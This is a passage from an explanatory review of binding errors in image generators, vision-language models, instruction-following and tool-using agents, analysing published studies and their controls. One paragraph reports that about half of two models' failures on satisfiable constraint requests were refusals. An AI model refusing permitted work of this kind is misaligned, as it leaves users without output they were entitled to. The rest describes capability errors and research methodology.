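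D_KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, so a value near zero means that asking for an octagon hardly changes what the generator draws.

They suspected that the requested property was still present in the early layers of the text encoder but had become too faint by the last. They therefore added a fifth of the first layer's output, c_first, to the final encoding, c_final, during the early denoising steps:

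c = c_final + 0.2 c_first

A separate model then estimated the probability that each picture matched its prompt. The average rose from 0.625 to 0.707 for Stable Diffusion 3.0 and from 0.596 to 0.621 for version 2.1.

Won and colleagues justify the change with a theorem that later layers cannot contain more information about the prompt than earlier ones. But the layers could contain equal amounts, and the theorem does not establish which layer's information a generator can use. The improved scores are therefore better evidence than the theorem. They suggest that the encoder was part of the problem, but most of the shortfall remained.

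Newer generators do better but have not solved the problem. Nano Banana Pro averaged 0.819 on the same prompts. When asked for a pentagonal Moon, it drew a pentagon that was not recognisable as the Moon. When asked for paisley-patterned pyramids at Giza, it spread the pattern across the whole picture.

Some of these failures are omissions, and others are binding errors. When Stable Diffusion 3.0 draws a round Earth, it omits a property specified in the prompt, and no other object receives that property. Paisley on the sky and sand is a binding error because the prompt did not assign the pattern to either. A strong association can therefore cause binding errors indirectly, if it keeps a property off the right object and the property ends up on another.

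Some apparent examples have simpler explanations. Liang and colleagues asked GPT-Image-2 for a white tennis ball, got a yellow-green one, and attributed the color to the model's knowledge of tennis balls. But their prompt also included visible "yellow felt fibers", so the model may have been following both parts of a confusing request.

Human expectations seem to work in a similar way. A person who glances at a familiar object in an unusual colour may fill in the usual colour. In both cases, a strong association can outweigh weak information about what is there. The human findings therefore help predict which requests are risky. For example, they suggest that a purple banana will cause more trouble than a purple car.

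They are less useful for predicting when the errors will occur. People mostly fill in the expected colour when they aren't attending to the object, and looking at it properly should correct the mistake. The generator can fail even when load is minimal, with one object and one short description in the prompt. It also has the whole prompt available at every step, so it can't miss the unusual word the way a person misses part of a brief display.

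### Words written in the scene

Text meant to appear in an image, such as the words on a sign, can also affect the objects around it. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic leakage. If a sign mentions a suitcase, for example, the generator may put a suitcase next to the sign. This is a binding error because the generator applies words meant only for the sign to another part of the scene.

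Li and colleagues measured the effect with 60 harmless additions, such as an extra object, a colour or a kind of lighting, and generated 360 pictures with each of six generators. They hid the written words so that a vision-language model couldn't read them, then had the model score from 0 to 1 whether the addition appeared elsewhere in the picture.

| Generator | Share of words written correctly | Average leakage score |
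|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| LongCat | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| FLUX-2-dev | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Nano-Banana-2 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

For comparison, they scored pictures made from the same prompts with different written words. None of those scores exceeded 0.5, so the rest of the prompt does not explain the leakage. Poor spelling is not enough to explain it either, because GPT-Image-2 and Nano-Banana-2 wrote almost all the words correctly and still had the highest leakage scores.

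Some of this leakage may be a reasonable interpretation of the prompt, since captions and subtitles usually relate to the picture around them. A stricter test would specify in the prompt that the text is unrelated to the rest of the scene. Even so, the generators with the highest scores on attribute binding can still apply part of a prompt outside the place it was meant for. Research on crowded displays would not predict this, because the leakage can occur with only one sign in the scene.

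### Rewriting the prompt

Many systems now have a language model rewrite the prompt before the generator receives it. Hu and colleagues tested this on GenOlympiad, a set of 801 very difficult prompts. GPT-Image-2.5 produced a picture that met every requirement in 14.9% of tasks with the original prompts and in 33.0% after GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them.

| Kind of task | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
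|---|---|---|
| Working out something the prompt leaves unstated | 6.5 | 55.8 |
| Writing text in the picture | 30.4 | 62.2 |
| Keeping details consistent across the picture | 9.8 | 27.2 |
| Contradicting common sense | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Quantities and precise measurements | 13.2 | 24.3 |
| Perspective and three-dimensional layout | 18.4 | 12.5 |
| All nine kinds of task | 14.9 | 33.0 |

The benchmark covers much more than binding, and the largest gain was on tasks that require calculation or reasoning. One prompt is for 23 dice that add up to 131. A language model can work out the number on each die in advance, so the generator only has to draw them. This improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the generator binds properties to objects more accurately.

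The consistency tasks, which include comics where a character has to keep the same hat, clothes and rings in every panel, are closer to binding. A rewritten prompt could help by repeating these details for each panel, so that the generator does not have to carry them over from one panel to the next. The smaller gain on tasks that contradict common sense suggests that clearer wording weakens learned associations without removing them.

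Adding detail to a prompt is not always enough. Another rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1, and in *LogicVal*, more detailed wording raised GPT-Image-2's success rate only from 58% to 61%. The rewriter's ability to solve the problem therefore seems to matter more than the length of its description. The gain on GenOlympiad is slightly uncertain because Hu and colleagues excluded pictures their judge could not check, so the two scores may not cover exactly the same tasks.

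Language models did even better when they bypassed the image generator. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5 by writing a web page that drew the picture, although the results were less attractive. In such a program, the colour of each shape is part of the instruction that draws it, so it cannot spread to another object through attention maps. Hu and colleagues did not test whether this explains any of the advantage, and much of it may again come from better reasoning.

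## Whether handling items one at a time removes the errors

People avoid most illusory conjunctions by attending to objects one after another. If models misbind because they process many objects together, handling the objects one at a time should reduce their errors too. A vision-language model already generates its answer one token at a time, but its vision encoder processes the whole image in a single pass.

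In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models fail at tasks people find easy. They showed people and four models sets of six figures, five of which followed the same geometric rule, and asked for the odd one out. Across 37 rules, models were less accurate on those that took people longer (correlation −0.73). But people's accuracy also correlated with the models' (0.75), so the slow rules may just have been harder. Experiments that make a model handle items separately are better evidence.

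### Pointing to each object

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested this most directly. They found reusable codes in Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 (a correlation of 0.83 with the reusable pattern and 0.56 with the dedicated one) and Gemma 3 (0.62 and 0.46). They expected that attending to one object at a time would keep similar distractors from interfering while the model kept using these codes.

They first studied Molmo-7B, an open model trained to "point" by writing an object's coordinates. To count the people in a photograph, it writes the coordinates of each person and then the total. Its training did not specify where its transformer attention should go. For each point, the researchers therefore compared the written coordinates with the centre of the model's attention on the image:

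x_centre = Σ x · A(x, y) / Σ A(x, y)

A(x, y) is the attention weight at each position, and the sums leave out weights below 90% of the maximum. The vertical centre uses the same formula with y. The two locations matched most closely in layer 19, so the model was attending to the object it was pointing to. The formula keeps only the largest weights, so it does not show how much attention still went to other objects.

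Next, they replaced the attention map for one point with the map for another. This changed the written coordinates most in layer 19, because of a few attention heads they call search heads. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads. Blocking a few of them from the image substantially reduced its accuracy, while blocking randomly chosen heads did not.

The replacements also show how Molmo tracks its progress when counting. Suppose it is counting ten people in a fixed order. If its attention moves to the seventh person when it should be on the third, it continues with the eighth and never returns to those it skipped. If its attention moves back to the third person when it should be on the seventh, it points to the third again and then resumes with the seventh. It seems to track how far it has got in the order, not which people it has counted.

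### What training to point improves

Haputhanthri and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 search scenes with 50 coloured letters each. One version answered directly, while the other first listed each letter's coordinates, shape and colour in turn, stopping if it reached the target. Every training scene had at most one target, from one of six colour-letter pairs such as a gray F. The test targets came from ten other pairs, such as a gray T. They also trained versions to count up to ten objects and tested them on 11 to 15.

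| Test | Direct answer | Pointing first |
|---|---|---|
| One target from a new pair | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| Up to 50 targets from a new pair | Generalised poorly | Generalised well |
| Counting 11–15 drawn objects | Fell to 0% | Generalised well |
| Counting 11–15 objects in photographs | Generalised poorly | Generalised better |

Both versions struggled with photographs even when there were ten objects or fewer.

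Pointing clearly generalised better, but these results are weaker evidence about binding. The direct version could already find a single gray T among 49 distractors that shared its colour or shape. It failed when there were more targets, which should make the search easier. A scene of 50 gray Ts has no other colours or shapes to misbind, so a wrong answer cannot be a binding error. Haputhanthri and colleagues suggest that the direct version learned a statistical shortcut, perhaps looking for one odd letter. The new pairs were also new only as targets, because a gray T could be a distractor when the target was a gray F.

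The counting test has a similar problem. The direct version had never learned to answer with a number above ten, while the pointing version numbered each object and could copy the last number. A control version that wrote the same numbered descriptions with dots in place of the coordinates did worse than the pointing version, so numbering does not explain the whole advantage. Giving the coordinates after the description was also less effective than giving them before it. The coordinates seem to help the model select an object before it identifies the object's features.

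The models that Campbell and colleagues tested still failed on crowded displays after describing every shape, possibly because a description such as "green T" does not record which green T the model means. Coordinates would record that.

Pointing also required training, since the original Qwen2.5-VL counted very poorly when Haputhanthri and colleagues prompted it to point. They trained it mainly on pointing sequences generated from drawn scenes, and they acknowledge that supplying such sequences for every kind of task is probably not feasible. A written search is also not always necessary, since Claude Opus 4.8 did well in Wick's search task without one.

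### Dividing the picture

Researchers can also divide the picture for the model, as Campbell and colleagues did in an analogy task. Each of the 200 trials had a source pair of coloured shapes and two target pairs. If the objects in the source pair had the same shape but different colours, the model had to choose the target pair whose objects also matched in shape but not in colour. The three pairs appeared either together in one image or in three separate images. The researchers also asked directly about features and relations. The table shows accuracy with one image, then with three.

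| Task | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Gemini Ultra 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the matching pair | 91% to 99% | 99% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 56% to 60% |
| Say whether two objects share a feature | 80% to 91% | 88% to 98% | 92% to 99% | 84% to 89% |
| Report every colour and shape | 85% to 100% | 97% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Report one feature of one object | 95% to 98% | 86% to 94% | 100% to 100% | 81% to 83% |

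GPT-4V's improvement from 85% to 100% is the clearest sign that separating the pairs reduces binding errors. Gemini, however, reported every feature correctly from the single image but chose the matching pair only slightly more often than chance, so binding does not explain its failure at the analogy.

GPT-4o and Gemini also did better when they reported all twelve features than when they reported one. They could evidently detect the features, so they may have failed to locate the object the question asked about. Listing every feature in a fixed order avoids the need to locate a particular object.

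Splitting the image is not fully serial either, because the model received all three images before it answered.

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, kept the picture whole but drew three horizontal lines across it, numbered the four resulting rows, and told the model to scan them in order. The table shows the results for flat drawings, first without the lines and instruction and then with them. The search score is the harmonic mean of accuracy when a target is present and accuracy when it is absent, so a model that always answers "absent" scores zero. The last column measures errors in describing a scene, so lower is better.

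| Model | Search score | Counting accuracy | Description errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 to 0.73 | 12% to 39% | 1.94 to 1.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 to 0.66 | 9% to 11% | 3.01 to 2.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 to 0.02 | 6% to 19% | 3.65 to 4.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.30 to 0.40 | 6% to 41% | 8.12 to 7.39 |

Scene description is the closest of these tasks to a test of binding, and performance on it improved least consistently. Its score is an edit distance, which does not distinguish binding errors from omissions.

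Further tests with GPT-4o suggest that the lines do more than divide the picture into smaller parts. Removing the row numbers eliminated most of the improvement in counting. If smaller regions explained the benefit, a grid should work better than rows, because it divides the picture more finely. The grid helped with search about as much as the rows did, but it raised the description errors from 1.81 to 2.43.

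On all four tasks that Izadi and colleagues tried, asking GPT-4o to think step by step helped less than adding the lines. Asking it to list the objects row by row also worked less well without the lines. On photographs, GPT-4o's counting accuracy rose from 30% to 36% with the lines and the instruction, but Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 19% to 17%.

### Models that crop and zoom

Some reasoning models can choose regions of an image to crop and enlarge while they work on an answer. According to *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026), OpenAI's o3 popularised this approach. It looks much more like human serial attention, but the crops often contribute little to the answer.

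*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on questions about fine details. It compared each model's accuracy with and without cropping, then replaced every crop the model requested with a random part of the same picture. The table shows four of the models on one benchmark, with changes in percentage points. A run counts as effective if at least one crop provided useful evidence, the model was not already almost certain of the answer, and it stopped cropping in time.

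| Model | Gain from cropping | Change with random crops | Effective runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.0 | +0.5 | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +4.4 | −48.2 | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +6.9 | −60.7 | 21% |
| Mini-o3 | +5.5 | −64.2 | 45% |

DeepEyes did just as well with random crops, so it was not relying on their content. The other three models' large drops in score exaggerate the value of the right crops, because these models often kept requesting new crops until they reached the limit. Mini-o3 did this in 85% of its runs. Forcing the models to answer recovered only part of the loss.

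To measure the value of a single crop, Wang and colleagues calculated

visual evidence gain = g(real crop) − g(random crop)

where g is the probability of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong one. For DeepEyes, the gain was less than 0.01 in either direction for 81% of crops. Almost all of Qwen3-VL-8B's improvement came from its effective runs.

Training to crop may also improve a model in other ways. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) attributes most of the gains to abilities the model still has without the tool. *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) reports that training DeepEyes on text reasoning, with no additional images, produced strong gains. Wang and colleagues could not test closed models such as o3, which may use crops better.

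These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can see small details. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests binding more directly, using photographs of three to six similar objects, such as a row of cars. A typical question is "What colour is the leftmost car?" A wrong answer counts as misbinding if it fits another car in the row. In one test, the researchers cropped the picture around the object in question. In another, they asked the model to list all the objects and their colours before answering. The last two columns show changes in percentage points.

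| Model | Misbinding with the full picture | Change with cropping | Change with listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.0% | −19.1 | +1.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 19.0% | −10.6 | −3.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 18.6% | −5.0 | +1.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 14.0% | −0.2 | −4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.7% | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 9.3% | +1.1 | Not tested |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 5.8% | +1.8 | Not tested |

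The crop results cover only the questions that ask for a colour, so their starting rates differ slightly from those in the table. Cropping helped the weakest models most and did not help the two strongest. Listing helped InternVL3 and MiniCPM, but LLaVA-1.5's overall accuracy fell from 54% to 32%.

After cropping removed most or all of the other objects, Gemini-3.5-Flash still gave another object's colour in 9.0% of its answers. Fragments of neighbouring objects left in the crop may explain some of these errors, but others are probably misperceptions that happened to match a neighbour's colour. Such chance matches must sometimes occur with full pictures too, so the misbinding rates of the strongest models may be overestimates.

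### Clutter, resolution and selection

Cropping and splitting can also enlarge the objects, which makes them easier to recognise. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) removed this confound by keeping the encoder and resolution the same and changing only how a classifier read the encoder's 729 patch vectors. Each picture contained one target, with one of six combinations of colour and shape, among 10 to 50 distractors. The researchers tested the classifier on pairs of pictures in which the target had swapped a feature with another object, so both pictures contained the same colours and shapes overall, and the classifier had to get both right.

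| How the classifier read the patches | Both drawings right | Both questions about a photograph right |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all patches | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Learned weighting of patches | 93.5% | 17.0% |
| Only the target's patches | 99.3% | 33.0% |
| Chance | 2.8% | 1.0% |

The photograph questions asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the upper and the lower animal. Selecting the right patches therefore helps a lot, even when the objects are no larger. But the learned weighting selects them in one step, so the benefit does not require handling the objects one at a time. Vision-language models can also weight patches through transformer attention, so the average understates what they can do.

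Enlarging an object with a close crop could make its details clearer but leave its parts less clearly grouped. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) tested whether a classifier could tell from an encoder's vectors that two patches belonged to the same object. The classifier succeeded 97.5% of the time for objects covering two to four patches, but only 61.6% for those covering 64 or more. The paper compared different objects, so enlarging a single object might have a smaller effect.

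Each method needs a further control to show whether it reduces binding errors, and why:

| Method | What else could explain the improvement | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Learning the task's format and numbering the objects | Count how often the written colour and shape come from different objects |
| Splitting the image | Less clutter and larger objects | Show each pair alone at its original size and position |
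| Drawing lines | Numbered landmarks | Draw the lines and numbers without the instruction to scan |
| Cropping | A larger target that the model no longer has to find | Keep the whole picture and the original question, but turn the other objects grey |

### Spacing between objects

*Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019) explains that crowding in people weakens as objects move further apart and mainly affects similar objects. Older image-recognition networks show a partly similar pattern. *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?* (2017) trained convolutional networks on single handwritten digits, then added other characters beside them. Recognition improved as the added characters moved further away, and characters similar to the digit impaired it more. But the networks only had to recognise a digit, so the results do not show whether features moved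 between objects.

Budny and colleagues come closest to a controlled test in vision-language models. They asked people and models to count one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either clearly separated or overlapped by 60% to 80%, and were either all one colour or each a different colour. Overlap made the models much less accurate, while people mainly slowed down. Distinct colours made the models significantly more accurate when the shapes overlapped. However, overlap hides the shapes' edges as well as bringing them closer together, and a counting error is not necessarily a binding error.

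Xu and colleagues found that about 81% of misbound answers came from a neighbour of the right object. Much of this would be expected by chance, because the rows are so short. A model that picks another object at random from a row of n will pick a neighbour with an average probability of 2/n, which is two thirds in a row of three. Across the whole benchmark, with equally many questions about each object, the average is about 60%.

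The remaining excess may not come from spacing either. A model that miscounts by one when looking for the third car from the left will report a neighbour's colour however far apart the cars are. Xu and colleagues point out that they recorded the order of the objects but not the distance between them.

No published experiment seems to measure how binding errors in current vision-language models change when only the spacing between objects varies. Such a test would keep the objects, their sizes and their order the same while widening the gaps. It should also compare objects that share an image token with objects that are equally close but fall in separate tokens. If errors declined gradually over larger distances, the pattern would resemble human uncertainty about location more than an effect of shared tokens.

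### Added load

Long contexts and second tasks are the nearest counterparts in models to the load that causes errors in people, but neither closely matches the human experiments. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) added irrelevant material to questions about images. Irrelevant objects in the picture lowered accuracy without making the models reason for much longer, and irrelevant text in the picture had a similar effect. Irrelevant text in the prompt also lowered accuracy, but it made the models reason for longer. The location of the added material therefore matters as well as the amount, but accuracy alone does not show whether the models attached properties to the wrong objects.

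Text-only tests measure something closer to binding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that filler sentences weakened two of the mechanisms that models use to retrieve the right item. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) gave small language models four similar facts about invented names and measured how often the right name ranked above the other three. Increasing the distance to the right fact also changed the spacing between the facts, so the experiment could not separate the two effects. The paper's main conclusions therefore come from comparing models at the same distance.

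No published test seems to have given a vision-language model a second task and measured its binding errors. The human procedure would need some changes, because the image stays available to a model after the second task. Researchers could show coloured letters between two digits and require an immediate answer, without written reasoning, under three conditions:

1. The model reports only the letters and their colours.
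2. It first gives the sum of the digits, then reports the letters.
3. It first copies a number of the same length from the prompt, then reports the letters.

The third condition controls for the extra output. If a second task affects models as it affects people, the second condition should produce the most exchanged colours, without a similar rise in colours that were not shown. If both kinds of error rise together, the second task has probably made the model worse at seeing the letters or more likely to guess.

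## Whether constraints and instructions fail as visual features do

A binding error requires at least two entities, so a model has little opportunity to make one when it writes a single essay, however many rules the essay has to follow. It has far more opportunity when it writes four notices, each with its own language and length. Most research on instruction following has tested requests of the first kind.

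### Many constraints on one text

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models requests for a short text with 1 to 12 constraints. The constraints were drawn from 36 types, such as writing an exact number of sentences, avoiding a letter, or making the first letters of the sentences spell a word. Programs checked whether each constraint was met, and a filter removed combinations that no text could satisfy.

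Average success per constraint fell steadily with the number of constraints, k:

average success per constraint = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Vasileva fitted this formula to requests with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the averages for nine to twelve with a mean error of 0.2 percentage points. Joint success (meeting every constraint) fell much faster, from 71% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, stayed above 50% up to six constraints, but 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer.

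Even in a single text, a model could swap the numbers in a request. Asked for three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, it might write two paragraphs of three sentences each. Vasileva's program would mark this as a failure, like any other wrong number of paragraphs, so the results don't show whether such swaps happen.

### Why the average does not forecast joint success

With eight constraints, the formula gives an average success rate of about 41% per constraint. If each constraint succeeded independently at that rate, all eight would succeed together less than 0.1% of the time (0.41⁸). The observed rate is 5.7%, about 70 times higher.

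Differences between models explain part of the gap. The table shows each model's own success rate at eight constraints, raised to the eighth power. The last row averages all 15 models, including those not shown.

| Model | Success per constraint | Joint success if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | 17.1% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 66.3% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.8% | 0.7% |
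| Llama 3.1 405B | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| Average of all 15 | 40.8% | 1.5% |

Calculating joint success for each model before averaging raises the forecast about twentyfold, and GPT-5.5 alone contributes three quarters of the total. An average that pools strong and weak models is therefore a poor predictor of how often any of them will satisfy a whole request.

Differences in difficulty between constraints shift the forecast only if easy and hard constraints end up together more or less often than chance. Suppose that half the constraints succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time, and that a request contains two of them drawn at random. Joint success is 81% for two easy constraints, 9% for a mixed pair and 1% for two hard ones. The average is 25%, the same as for two constraints that each succeed 50% of the time. The mix of easy and hard constraints may have differed from chance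 here, since the filter rejected about 82% of the possible sets of eight.

Weak correlations between pairs of constraints also add up. Vasileva measured whether pairs failed together using φ, a correlation that is 0 for unrelated outcomes and 1 for identical ones, and found a mean of 0.067. If every pair has this correlation because some responses are slightly better than others throughout, the forecast rises from 1.5% to about 2.7%.

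The rest of the gap may come from failures that spoil a whole response and so break many constraints at once. About half of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on requests that could be met were refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer between the required tags only 47% of the time, and when the tags were missing, the program scored the whole response, including any reasoning. Such failures would hardly affect the mean φ, because Vasileva took the median across models for each pair.

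Vasileva also reports that joint success exceeded an independence forecast by 26 points with one constraint and by about 1 point with twelve. With one constraint, however, joint success equals success per constraint, so a correct forecast could not be 26 points too low. The forecast seems to use success rates pooled over requests of all sizes, which underestimate success on short requests. The excess is therefore not evidence that models handle small sets of constraints especially well. Vasileva likewise attributes it to the base rates.

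### Accumulation or interference

Vasileva concludes that failures accumulate and that pairs of constraints do not interfere with each other. If two constraints competed, a model would tend to meet one and fail the other, which would make φ negative. Only one of 601 pairs had a φ below −0.05. If two constraints disrupted each other, they would often fail together, but most of the pairs with the highest φ had a simpler explanation. For example, a required number of sentences and a word spelled by the sentences' first letters had a φ of 0.50, because writing the wrong number of sentences breaks both.

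This is good evidence against strong conflicts between particular constraints, but φ can miss some forms of interference because it compares outcomes only when both constraints are present. If forbidding a letter made it harder to spell a word with the first letters of the sentences, whether or not the model avoided the letter, success at spelling the word would fall, but φ could still be zero. A better test would hold the number of constraints constant and compare success on one constraint as the others vary.

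Extra chances to fail explain only part of the result, as with the image generators in ConceptMix, because the success rate of each constraint also fell, from about 72% with one constraint to 41% with eight. Something about the larger requests made every constraint harder to satisfy, and a limit shared by all the constraints would do this without linking any particular pair.

Part of the limit was the space available for the answer. When Vasileva gave DeepSeek V4 Pro more output tokens, it kept 88% of its success rate with each added constraint, up from 73%. Success fell about twice as fast with structural constraints, such as the number of words or paragraphs, as with lexical ones, such as including or avoiding a word. Vasileva suggests that models struggle most with constraints they have to track throughout the text.

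Three methods of improving joint success, each tested on three models, had limited effects. Telling the models to plan first made no consistent difference. Asking them to check and revise their answers added nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus, 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models tended to fail the same requests repeatedly, so taking the best of five attempts raised joint success by up to 22 to 24 points, less than half of the 51 to 54 points expected if attempts failed independently.

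Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models*, defend the view that constraints do interfere. They generate 11 answers to a request and calculate how much success on constraint j drops when the model satisfies constraint i:

interference of i with j = (average score on j − average score on j when i is satisfied) / average score on j

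If the result exceeds 0.3, a language model writes an extra instruction to reconcile the two. For "comprehensive" and "within 200 words", it might suggest bullet points for the key details. The method reduced violations by 39% compared with ordinary prompting, in tests that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The improvement does not show that interference caused the violations. The method also adds instructions for constraints that seem unrelated, and clearer advice could help whether or not the constraints are related. With only eleven answers, if two unrelated constraints each succeed about half the time, the result will exceed 0.3 by chance in more than a tenth of cases.

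Both views may be right about different constraints. Being thorough in 200 words involves a trade-off. But Vasileva's filter removed outright contradictions, and the programs could not check qualities such as thoroughness. Neither study tests binding, because every constraint applies to the same text.

### Larger sets of rules

Models can follow far more than six rules if the rules are simple. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, asked GPT-4o mini to replace specific words with others in a meaningless text. With about 37 such rules, it made 95% of the replacements correctly. If a text called for each rule once and failures were independent, the model would still get the whole text right only about 15% of the time.

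Each of these rules pairs a word with its replacement, so a model can also make a binding error by using the replacement from another rule. Counting these errors separately from words left unchanged would make this a simple test of binding in text.

Kutomanov also reviews several studies relevant to the comparison with people. Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. With all 500, the best model included only 68%, and most errors at high word counts were omissions. Harada and colleagues combined up to ten instructions and could predict how often models followed all of them from the number of instructions alone, with an error of about 10%, even for new combinations. Any forecast from human research has to be more accurate than this simple count.

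Mittal added a second task, as in the human experiments. Models had to follow rules about the form of an answer while answering questions, solving arithmetic problems or retelling a long text. Compliance fell by 2% to 21%. It fell most for rules about the end of the answer, by up to 50%, and hardly at all for prohibitions. A second task can therefore make models neglect instructions, but this experiment does not show whether it makes them swap properties between entities.

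### Constraints on separate sections

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on documents in which each section had its own constraints. In an article about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section had to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Programs checked some constraints and a language model judged the rest. In other tasks, all the constraints applied to the whole document.

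The table shows average scores, mostly for how often models satisfy each constraint, so the rate of satisfying all constraints at once would be lower. The last column shows how a section's score changed when the researchers added constraints elsewhere in the document but kept the section's own constraints the same.

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole document | Change per step of added constraints elsewhere |
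|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | −1.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | −0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 | −0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 | −5.5% |

Constraints on other sections hardly lowered the strongest models' scores, so misplaced constraints can't have been very common. These models even scored higher on the section tasks than on the whole-document tasks, where constraints can't be misplaced, but the two kinds of task differ in other ways, so their scores are not directly comparable. Constraints on other sections did lower GPT-5 nano's scores, perhaps because it applied some of them to the wrong section, but a general effect of load would lower them too.

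Goldstein and colleagues check each constraint only in its own section. If a model is told to write the history section in German but writes the next section in German instead, the score shows that the history section failed but not that the German appeared elsewhere. Running every check on every section would show how often this happens. The count would need a correction for chance, since a section may satisfy another section's constraint by accident.

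### Numbers in optimisation problems

Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, asked models to turn descriptions of planning problems into programs for a mathematical solver. For example, a problem might describe a factory that makes a dozen products, each with its own profit and machine time. The model has to choose the right type of equations and put every number in the right place. Gao and colleagues call the second task "binding", but they also count miscopied numbers as binding errors, which they are not in the sense used here.

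A failure counted as a binding error if the program had the right number of variables and constraints but gave the wrong optimum. Nine models were tested on 248 problems about allocating resources, and by this rule binding errors made up 60% to 92% of each model's failures. They accounted for 25 of GPT-5's 30 failures and 16 of Claude Opus 4.6's 25.

The category is too broad to show how often values moved between entities, because it would also include a reversed inequality or a variable of the wrong type. Gao and colleagues do not report how many numbers the models moved and how many they miscopied, but they give an example of each. GPT-5 made a binding error in a problem with 12 variables and 13 constraints when it put the coefficient 3.16 from a constraint on safety risk into one on late deliveries as well. This changed the optimum only from 581.41 to 580.06. In another problem, Qwen2.5-7B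 replaced the supply capacities of all seven sources with 100, which looks more like an invention than a binding error.

Comparing each failed program with the correct one, number by number, could separate binding errors from feature errors. Gao and colleagues already made such a comparison for programs that gave the right answer. If a wrong number belongs to another product or constraint, the model probably put it in the wrong place, which would be a binding error. A number that appears nowhere in the problem corresponds to a feature error, and counting these would help correct for apparent binding errors that arise by chance.

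Their results also help separate the effect of the number of values from the effect of prompt length. On three types of problem, they put the numbers in a file for the program to read, so the model did not have to copy them. They then padded the shortened prompt with irrelevant text back to its original length. The table shows how many of 150 problems each model solved.

| Model | Numbers in the prompt | Numbers in a file | File and padding |
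|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 38.0% | 65.3% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 69.3% | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.3% | 100.0% | 98.7% |

Padding had no significant effect, so the models had trouble copying and placing the numbers, not with prompt length. Wang and Sun reached a similar conclusion in an experiment that Kutomanov describes. Models read a series of updates to named values and had to report the latest value for each name. With the length held constant, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two names to below 5% with 46. Some of these errors may have been old values of the right name, so they may not all be binding errors between entities.

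Gao and colleagues also report a less convincing result. Qwen models had to retrieve several random codes from a long text, and their accuracy fell from over 90% to zero between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues attribute this to small failure rates that compound. But the number of codes rose only from four to eight. If a model gets four right 90% of the time and failures are independent, it should get eight right about 81% of the time. The models could also write only 128 tokens, and eight 36-character codes probably need more, so the output limit may explain the fall to zero.

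### Agents that act on the wrong record

A model working as an agent uses software tools to carry out actions, and a binding error can make it email the wrong person or change the wrong account. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested single actions. The agents never chose the wrong tool, but those that acted without further checks chose the wrong entity in about a quarter of runs. The requests were deliberately difficult, and many of the errors involved ambiguous requests or recurring events, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

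In *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested eight models on 200 multi-step tasks. In one task, an agent finds the Northwind Global account, adds a note to "it", changes "its" renewal date and emails "that account's owner". Another account belongs to Northwind Labs. If the agent picks that one, it may perform each action correctly but for the wrong customer.

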